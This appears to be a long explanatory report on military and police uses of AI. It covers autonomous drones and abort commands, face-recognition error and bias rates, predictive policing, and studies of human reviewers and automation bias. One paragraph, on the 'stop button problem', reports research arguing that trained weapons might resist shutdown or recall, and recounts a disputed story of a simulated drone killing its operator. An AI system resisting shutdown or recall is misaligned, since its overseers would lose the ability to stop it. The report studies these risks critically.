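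Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, though there may have been earlier ones. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a drone that searches for targets without a communication link and had already attacked people at markets. But an AI system wrote that summary, and it needs to be checked against wreckage or witness accounts.

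Other reports describe tests, plans and intelligence warnings. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, and Meduza found no reports of deaths. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence on Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for targets themselves. Thomas's *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (2026) relays a story from The Atlantic based on two anonymous sources, who said preparations had stopped in July 2026. A Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed.

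Fully autonomous attacks still seem to be a small part of the war. Meduza reported that both armies had used machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of a drone's flight, after a pilot had chosen the target. Human pilots used satellite internet to fly many of the drones that raided Russian supply routes in 2026.

### Stopping one weapon

An operator normally stops a weapon in flight by sending an abort command, which requires a receiver on the weapon and a code that the enemy cannot forge. Since the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, nobody could have stopped them by radio, even without jamming. Such a drone would be hard to reconcile with a rule on timely deactivation like the one in the UN's draft text.

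The weapon also needs something safe to do after it aborts. If it explodes over a town, the debris can still hit people. If it disarms and lands, it leaves explosives on the ground, and the enemy can recover its technology. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, so Ukrainian experts were able to examine them intact.

When a drone loses its signal, flying home is safer, and many civilian drones do this. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well, but a weapon can find its way by comparing camera images with stored ones. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN note that American Tomahawk cruise missiles could do this in the 1980s. The same technique could in principle guide a drone back to its base, though one built for a one-way trip may not have enough fuel.

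The central difficulty is that designers must decide in advance what the weapon will do if it loses contact with its operator. Suppose a jammer cuts the link to the munition that hunts radars while it is behind enemy lines. If it aborts, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, and the army loses the benefit it wanted from autonomy. If it carries on, the operator can't stop it, even after seeing on another drone's video that a bus has pulled up beside the radar.

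Designers can compromise. They might let the munition continue for only ten minutes without a signal, or only against a radar that the operator had already confirmed. A longer period makes the weapon harder to defeat by jamming but also extends the time in which nobody can stop it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports that the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons called for a weapon to request further input or end the attack if it could not carry out its operator's intentions. A jammed weapon cannot request input, so it can only end the attack.

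An army can also protect the link. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a regiment whose pilots fly heavy attack drones by satellite internet from anywhere in Ukraine. One soldier said the new drones "don't lose signal". The regiment also uses the American-built Hornet, which carries a satellite terminal and costs only about $5,000. So jamming does not force an army to give up human control, at least while it has a satellite network that the enemy cannot block. But armies have other reasons to want autonomous drones. Such drones need no pilot, and drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, as Kramer notes.

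Without a reliable link, an army depends on the limits set before launch. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls on states to limit the target type, area, duration, scale and situation of use. A longer search raises the risk of a wrong attack. Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour cross the search area and the software mistakes one in twenty for a military truck. In six minutes about one vehicle passes, and the chance of a wrong attack is about 5 percent. In two hours twenty pass, and the chance that at least one triggers an attack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, if the errors are independent and no real target turns up first. A larger area has a similar effect because more vehicles cross it.

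Limits on time and area do not determine what a weapon attacks within them. In Kokhanovskyy's account, the area was almost the only limit, since the quadcopters attacked whatever they found there. A soldier with his hands up would have been as much a target as one who was firing. InternetUA also mentions the danger to civilians and Ukraine's own troops, and says such an attack requires careful planning. Even a well-chosen area is an effective limit only if the quadcopters navigate accurately.

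*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which people set out beforehand how an autonomous weapon must behave, so that someone remains responsible for what it does later. These directives work well when the weapon's communications are jammed, because they do not depend on a signal. They work less well when the situation changes unexpectedly, which is when a commander would most want to send an abort order.

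Some researchers worry that a weapon might receive an order to stop and not obey it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls this the stop button problem. It argues that autonomous weapons may resist shutdown or recall under some conditions, because training that rewards a system for destroying targets can also teach it to avoid whatever prevents this, including its operator's orders. Kayser and Pletsch recall a US Air Force officer's story about a simulated drone that killed its operator for this reason. The Air Force denied that the test took place. None of the attacks in Libya or Ukraine involved anything like this, and a missing antenna or a jammed radio is a much simpler reason for a weapon not to stop.

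### Too little time, or too many weapons

A good link doesn't help if the operator has no time to use it. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and the ship's gun must open fire by the time the missile is 2 kilometres away. The missile covers those 4 kilometres in about 13 seconds. If the computer needs 4 seconds to confirm the track, the officer has about 9 seconds to veto the shot. With a missile three times as fast, the officer has less than half a second.

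The officer also relies mostly on the same radar that the computer has just used, and so often has no independent reason to overrule it. The risks are lopsided too, because a mistaken veto could sink the ship. In those conditions almost anyone would let the gun fire, so the veto is nominal. The crew's real decisions come earlier, when they turn on the automatic mode and choose which directions to keep clear. Kayser and Pletsch are right that users beside the gun can switch it off, but that mostly helps with changes the crew can see coming, such as an airliner due to pass in ten minutes. Even with more time, a crew can make the wrong decision, as the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

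Operators can face the same shortage of time with slow weapons if many need approval at once. According to Small Wars Journal, Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step. If all 64 asked a single operator for approval within two minutes, that person would have less than two seconds for each. Eight operators would have 15 seconds for each. An army that does not want to pay for eight will be tempted to let one person approve the whole group at once. That may be reasonable against a wave of Shaheds, where almost everything in the air is a weapon, but would be much more dangerous against vehicles on a road.

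An abort order also has to reach every drone. If an army launched 1,000 and jamming cut off a tenth of them, an order to stop would leave 100 still attacking. If the drones all ran the same software, their mistakes wouldn't be independent either. An error rate of one in fifty might mean about 20 wrong attacks scattered over a night, or no errors for weeks and then dozens of drones attacking the same type of bus because the training images didn't include it. An operator who noticed after the first few hits could save the other buses only if the remaining drones had a working link.

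## How do police use AI, and how well does it work?

Face recognition is the most thoroughly tested AI tool that police use, and it can now be very accurate. In the latest annual figures from London's Metropolitan Police, about one live alert in 200 pointed to the wrong person. But accuracy depends heavily on the settings. At one setting, the software that British police use to search custody photographs produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The evidence for crime prediction is weaker. Some trials found a benefit and others found none, and Chicago abandoned its list of people at risk of being involved in shootings.

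### How software matches a face

Facial recognition software first locates a face in an image. A neural network then converts the face into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. No single number corresponds to a simple feature such as the width of the nose. Engineers train the network on many photographs of each person until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people do not.

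The software compares two faces by calculating a similarity score from their vectors. One common method scales each vector to a length of one, multiplies the corresponding entries and adds up the results. Suppose vectors had only three entries, and a wanted man's photograph gave (0.8, 0.6, 0). A passer-by with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one with (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.36.

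The police choose a threshold, and the software ignores any score below it. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some police forces use 0.6 for live recognition. At that setting, only the first passer-by would trigger an alert. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed suspects. Each company has its own scale, so a score of 0.6 in one product can't be compared with 0.6 in another.

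Live facial recognition uses cameras on a van or lamp post and compares every passer-by with the watchlist within seconds. Almost none of these people are on the list, so the software has to reject tens of thousands of faces for each handful of wanted people it finds.

A retrospective search starts with a photograph taken during or after a crime, perhaps by a doorbell camera. The software ranks the faces in a database by similarity, and a trained operator looks through the top candidates. Without a minimum similarity score, the search returns candidates even when the culprit is not in the database, and then all of them are wrong. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national system, British police run about 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. They must treat the results as intelligence and look for other evidence before acting.

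Officers can also photograph someone they have stopped and use a phone to run a facial recognition search. South Wales and Gwent police do this, and the Metropolitan Police have begun a six-month trial.

### How many alerts are wrong?

Police cannot measure how many wanted people their facial recognition cameras miss, because nobody knows who walked past undetected. To estimate the miss rate, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, sent about 400 volunteers past the cameras at five police operations in London and Cardiff in 2022. It then ran the video through software from NEC, the Metropolitan Police's supplier, using watchlists that included the volunteers. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported that the software detected 89 percent of the volunteers. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the software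 gave a false alert for about one in 6,000 people who were not on the list.

With 1,000 faces on the watchlist, the false alert rate fell to one in 60,000, because the software compared each passer-by with a tenth as many people. A force that adds names to its watchlist therefore gets more false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that a rival product performed almost the same, with a detection rate of 89 percent and a false alert rate of one in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000.

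An error rate of one in 6,000 sounds tiny, but wanted people are rare too. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the software detects 90 percent of those 20. That gives 18 correct alerts. The number of false alerts depends on the other 99,980 people:

| False-alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 100 | 85% |
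| 1 in 6,000 | 18 | 17 | 48% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18 | 1 | 5% |

So at one in 6,000, an officer who responds to an alert is about as likely to stop the wrong person as the right one. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, suggests a rate below one in 1,000 for most operations. That is a weak safeguard, because in this example more than four in five alerts would be wrong at that limit.

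The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. If only two of the 100,000 people were on it, even the best system in the table would produce one false alert for every 1.8 correct ones, so more than a third of its alerts would be wrong.

According to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, 87.5 percent of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56 percent in 2025. According to the force's latest annual report, its cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which the force classed ten as false. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests, and more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

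Ten false alerts in three million faces is a rate of one in 300,000. At the rate NPL measured, one in 6,000, there would have been 500. The gap probably has several causes. False alerts drop steeply as the threshold rises, and NPL recorded none at 0.64, only slightly above the default of 0.6. The Met may also use smaller watchlists on some days. The count also depends partly on how staff classify alerts that nobody followed up, since a force can be sure an alert was correct only if someone checks the person's identity.

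More recent figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police's statement *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in the previous year. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert among 470,000 faces at fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, where police made 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026.

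Accurate facial recognition software can still be a poor use of money. British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial at London railway stations that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led to one false match and no arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). Police in Croydon made 173 arrests after scanning slightly fewer faces. False alerts don't explain the difference, because each site had one. The difference suggests that where the police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist matter at least as much as the software.

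The arrest totals also don't measure how much live recognition adds. Police would have caught some of those 962 people anyway, perhaps later, and could have used the same officers for other work. A useful study would compare arrests, crime and cost in similar areas with and without the cameras. Zoë Garbett, a Hackney councillor who opposes the technology, complained to South East Londoner that there had been little formal evaluation of this kind. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live recognition in March 2026, and use is growing. The government plans to buy 40 more vans, and in June, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported that the Met would extend live recognition to Soho and the West End.

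### Who gets the false matches?

The clearest evidence of racial bias comes from the retrospective system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was among the roughly 180,000 faces in the test database.

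NPL then ran searches for people who were not in the database, so that any match above the threshold was false. These are the results for several thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
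| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 0.1 percent for white women and 0.4 percent for Black men. The rate was much higher for Black women than for Black people in general. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the software then missed more people, including 13 percent of Black people and 2 percent of Asian people.

The person at risk of a wrong match is usually someone with an old custody photograph who resembles the suspect and may become a suspect too. Custody databases contain only people police have arrested, so any inequality in past arrests carries over into who can be wrongly matched. NPL also found that the mix of people whose photographs police search for can affect the racial balance of the results more than the algorithm does.

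Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, well before the public did, and ordered a higher threshold for a match. At that threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

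It is hard to say how many useful leads the police would have lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 percent of the correct matches. If the same were true of real searches, most of the lost leads would have been false. But NPL used clear photographs, and a blurred CCTV image can score low even against a photo of the right person, so the forces may also have lost many correct matches. They could have found out by checking a sample of the lost leads against case outcomes.

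The Home Office would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. Its summary gives a detection rate of over 99 percent at the operational setting. In NPL's table, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the racial differences are large. The Home Office replied that trained officers review every result. Human review may well catch many of the errors, but NPL did not test it.

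The software is also old. Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in NPL's tests, the replacement found the right person every time and made no false matches for any group across a range of thresholds. So bias of this size is avoidable in face recognition. The Home Office says it will monitor the new system in use, which matters because real photographs will be worse than the test ones. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, Jones (2026) said the police inspectorate would also look for wrongful arrests linked to retrospective searches.

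The evidence of bias in live recognition is less clear, largely because there are so few false alerts to study. NPL found no statistically significant racial difference in NEC's software at thresholds of 0.6 or above, but at lower thresholds the software produced significantly more false alerts for Black people. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge points out that the Met ran its 2016 to 2019 trials at 0.55, before anyone had done this test.

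NPL reached a similar verdict on the Corsight product. It judged the software fair at a threshold of 55, where the software produced seven false alerts from three volunteers, none of them white. Seven alerts are too few to prove bias or rule it out. At a threshold of 45 there were 48 false alerts, and the false alert rate was 5 percent for Black women and zero for white women, with a watchlist ten times larger than police would normally use.

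In the Met's annual figures, eight of the ten people wrongly identified were Black. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force as saying the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40 percent and everyone faced the same risk of being misidentified, at least eight of the ten would be Black by chance about once in 80 times. If it was half, this would happen about once in 18 times. The Met's claim therefore holds only if its cameras mostly scanned crowds with a very large Black population, or if it used a different comparison.

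Even if the imbalance is real, it could come from the watchlist rather than the algorithm, though the effect on the person stopped would be the same. False matches tend to pair people who look alike, so a watchlist with many young Black men will produce more false alerts for young Black men. Campaigners at Big Brother Watch make this argument about the Met's watchlists.

### Predicting crime by place

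Predictive policing by place relies on the fact that crime clusters. After a burglary, nearby homes face a higher risk for a few days or weeks, partly because burglars return to streets they know. PredPol, an American company later renamed Geolitica, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Its software divided a city into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) on each side, calculated the risk in each from the type, place and time of past crimes, and highlighted a few for officers to visit on each shift.

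The main theoretical objection is that police data record where police looked as well as where crime happened. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and one patrol. Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in North and each blue ball for one in South. Every morning the police draw a ball, send the patrol to the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol records a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

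First suppose that both districts have the same amount of crime, but six of the first ten balls are red because police used to patrol North more. North then gets 60 percent of the patrols, on average, and so about 60 percent of the new records, which seem to confirm the old ones. Chance can push the share up or down early on, but nothing pulls it back towards the true figure of 50 percent.

The result is more extreme if crime rates differ slightly. Suppose a patrol records a crime on 6 percent of its days in North and 5 percent in South. If the urn starts half red, then 6 of every 11 new balls will be red, or 55 percent. That raises North's share of the patrols, which raises its share of the records. When the urn is 90 percent red, 91.5 percent of the new balls are red (0.9 × 6 / (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5)). Ensign and colleagues proved that North eventually gets all the patrols, although it has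 only 55 percent of the crime.

Their correction is to have the police draw a second ball after the patrol records a crime, and add a new ball only if the second is of the other colour. When the urn is 90 percent red, a recorded crime in North then adds a ball 10 percent of the time, and one in South 90 percent of the time. The expected number of new red balls per day is 0.9 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.0054, and of new blue balls 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0045, a ratio of 6 to 5, which matches the true crime rates. Both shares appear in both products, so the ratio is the same whatever the mix of balls in the urn, and North's share settles at 55 percent.

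This discards a lot of data, which would be a serious drawback in a small town with little crime. It also assumes that a patrol notices the same fraction of crimes in both places. The model fits some offences much better than others. Police find most drug dealing by looking for it, whereas victims report most burglaries and car thefts regardless of where police patrol. PredPol's developers said they left out drug crime for this reason. Ensign and colleagues found that adding crimes reported by the public weakens the loop but does not remove it as long as the data also include crimes that patrols discover.

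In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police drug records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although survey data suggested that drug use was similar between the two groups. This was a simulation, and Oakland's police did not patrol that way.

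Field trials have had mixed results on whether patrols guided by crime predictions reduce crime. The most favourable is *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler and colleagues, 2015), which compared an algorithm with police analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. The areas the algorithm chose had 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those the analysts chose. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm were associated with a 7.4 percent fall in crime, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. Mohler had co-founded PredPol, a predictive policing company, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another trial by the same team.

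Independent trials found weaker evidence that predictive policing reduces crime. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), a RAND Corporation study in Louisiana, found no significant difference in property crime between districts with and without predictions. The trial was small, and not every district followed the plan. *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) found 31 percent less property crime than expected where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but there were too few crimes to rule out chance. Unmarked cars had no such effect. This suggests that any benefit came from the visible police presence, which might have worked just as well in places an analyst had chosen.

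In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, an investigation for the news site The Markup, Sankin and Mattu (2023) compared 23,631 Geolitica predictions from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the right type at the predicted place and time, a success rate below half a percent.

That number should be compared with chance. If a town has 600 boxes and one relevant burglary per shift, a box picked at random will be right about 0.17 percent of the time. Software could be twice as good as chance, or twice as good as an analyst, and still be wrong more than 99 percent of the time. That improvement may help an officer decide where to drive, but it is far too weak to justify suspecting someone for being in the box. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the predictions, so patrols were not deterring the crimes the software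 had predicted.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago tried to predict who would be involved in a shooting. Its Strategic Subject List began as a pilot in 2013 with 426 people. An algorithm had picked them largely because past arrests linked them to homicide victims. Police were meant to contact them, warn them and offer help.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions Put into Practice*. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suspected that some officers used the list to look for suspects after a shooting.

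The algorithm did find people in danger. Three of the 426 people on the list were among the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year, a risk of 0.7 percent, which is nearly 50 times the Chicago average. But the other 423 were not killed, and even perfect protection for everyone on the list would have prevented only three of the 405 deaths.

The police kept expanding the project, and a later version scored nearly 400,000 people from 0 to 500. In January 2020, Chicago's inspector general reported that the police had stopped using it in November 2019. The inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable and objected that they could count against people whose arrests had never led to a conviction.

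Prediction has improved since then. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller and colleagues, 2022) found that 13 percent of the 500 Chicago residents its model ranked at highest risk were shot within 18 months. That is high enough to make an offer of help worthwhile, even though about seven in eight people on the list would not be shot in that time. The READI Chicago programme used a similar model to choose some of the men to whom it offered jobs and therapy. In a randomised trial, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024) found no significant change in their overall measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 percent, but after adjusting for having tested several outcomes, the researchers could not rule out chance. Chicago's police had a much weaker prediction and no comparable help to offer.

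### Written reports and immigration checks

Some American police now use language models to draft their reports. The best-known product, Axon's Draft One, transcribes audio from an officer's body camera and turns it into a narrative for the officer to edit. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in New Hampshire, found that officers did not finish their reports any faster, although saving time is the main selling point.

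In Heber City, Utah, where police were testing AI report-writing software in the winter of 2025–26, a draft report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background, the local television station Fox 13 reported. That mistake was obvious, but an invented threat or a wrong name could easily go unnoticed. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep its original draft, so a defence lawyer could not later tell which sentences the officer had written. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago noted that an immigration agent had asked ChatGPT to write an account of an incident from a short description and some images. She said this might explain why agents' reports did not match their body-camera footage.

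US immigration agents also have a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs for a name and immigration status. Agents often scan people they have already stopped, so a false match can lead straight to detention. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said Immigration and Customs Enforcement officials had told his staff that they treated a match as "definitive" and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate. In January 2026, 404 Media reported on an agent's court testimony about a woman detained in Oregon. The agent had scanned her face twice, and the app had returned two different names, both wrong.

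## Does human checking catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, but often too few to make a bad system safe. In two experiments, a robot gave people random advice about whether to kill, and they usually reversed their own judgement when it disagreed with them. In police trials in London, officers rejected 16 of 42 face-recognition alerts, yet most of the people they stopped had been misidentified. Reviewers seem to do better when they have enough time, can see evidence that the software didn't use, and soon find out whether they were right.

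### What a reviewer needs

If software labels a truck as an enemy radar, the officer who has to approve the strike needs time to look at the case. They also need evidence from another source, such as a second drone's video, because someone who sees only a yellow box on a screen can do little except agree with the software. They need to know how the software tends to fail, for instance by confusing radar trucks with mobile cranes. And they must be able to refuse without harming their career.

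The rate on the first day of the war on Iran was a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target for 30 minutes would take 500 person-hours, or about 21 reviewers working without pause. Eight-hour shifts would require 63 people, and a second independent review of every target would raise that to 125. An armed force that once put 2,000 people in a targeting cell has enough people to do this. So if reviewers get only seconds for each target prepared in advance, the likely reason is that commanders assigned too few reviewers.

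Extra staff help less with a moving target, because adding reviewers doesn't shorten a 30-minute review. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be 30 kilometres away.

Reviewers can lose the freedom to reject targets even if no rule forbids it. Suppose the software is right about 990 of 1,000 targets. A reviewer catches half of the ten errors but also wrongly rejects 2 percent of the genuine targets. The reviewer then rejects about 25 targets, of which about 20 are genuine. To a commander who needs targets, this person looks obstructive and usually mistaken, although they have prevented five wrongful attacks. Unless the commander expects this pattern, the reviewer will soon learn to approve nearly everything.

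More accurate software can also make reviewers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people follow wrong advice more often when the aid giving it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice. People often cite two military disasters as examples, one for each mistake, though neither is a pure case.

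On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when its radar picked up Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter jet, and Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the ship destroyed the plane seven minutes after detecting it. Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

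The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew had misread data from Aegis, the ship's combat system, on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the Pentagon acknowledged these errors but cleared the crew and blamed Iran's actions. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected the computer's correct output.

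*The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School about a US warship's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, examines the possibility that the airliner's computer-assigned track number was swapped with another aircraft's. If so, a sailor who looked up the airliner's altitude under the old number would have seen the other aircraft's altitude, and the crew would have mistaken accurate data about that aircraft for data about the airliner.

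During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews trusted a system that was wrong and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The batteries shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles in the campaign, only about four for each friendly aircraft they hit.

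SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries worked largely automatically, that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and that the equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft "performed very poorly". According to MIT Technology Review, the board also thought the army had deployed too many batteries because intelligence had overestimated Iraq's forces. The manufacturer, Raytheon, replied that the report confirmed the Patriot had performed as designed. Even if that is true, it doesn't excuse a design that left crews so dependent on the software.

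The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after the shootdowns, has written about the lessons for other automated weapons. The crews that shot down the two jets and the airliner needed a quick and reliable way to check what they were looking at. The lessons are hard to reduce to a rule about trusting machines more or less, because less trust might have saved the jets but wouldn't have helped the airliner.

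### Random advice, deadly stakes

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of the Patriot crews' task. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice that was randomly right or wrong, and respondents could change their answer.

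Respondents with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often after advice from the AI, 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least about AI and 16 percent for those with the strongest background. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Many respondents also had good reason to accept help, since they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than guessing.

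A better measure is the share of changes that were improvements. Among respondents who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Knowing more about AI apparently helped them tell good advice from bad.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier respondents of similar age and education. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and did much better in practice, getting 77 percent correct against the civilians' 52 percent. The researchers adjusted for both but could not adjust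 for the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure seems to include trials in which the respondent was right from the start and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants a memory task and reminded them that their mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

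| | In person (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's first answers were mostly right, but participants abandoned so many of them when the robot disagreed that their final answers were less accurate than chance. When the robot agreed, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, although its agreement was random and therefore no evidence that they were correct. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants gave way in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65 percent with a simpler machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

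Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real military procedures. Their participants weren't soldiers, felt unsure of their first answers and could not look at the evidence again. Deferring to a real system that is usually right would often be sensible, but these participants heard from a worthless adviser 12 times and mostly kept trusting it, probably because nobody told them which answers had been correct. People who approve air strikes may be in a similar position if they rarely learn who was in the buildings they targeted.

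People may be warier of a machine that gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people's written reasons are weaker evidence than their actions. An officer who would never let software decide whether killing is justified may still accept its classification of a man as a fighter, which can largely determine whether killing him is considered justified.

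### Checking faces in London

Field studies of reviewers at work are rare. One of the most detailed, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), covers six of the Met's early operations with live facial recognition. When the software reported a match, officers in a control room compared the passer-by's face with the watchlist photograph and decided whether colleagues should stop the person.

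Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray analysed, the officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom eight were the right person and 14 were not.

The checks did some good. Only eight of the 42 matches (19 percent) proved correct, but 36 percent of the stops were based on correct matches. Some of the rejected matches paired people of different genders or ethnicities, which an officer can often see at a glance. The officers also became more critical. They accepted the first seven matches, six of which were wrong, and then rejected 16 of the remaining 35. It probably helped that, unlike Holbrook's participants, they usually learned within minutes whether they had been right.

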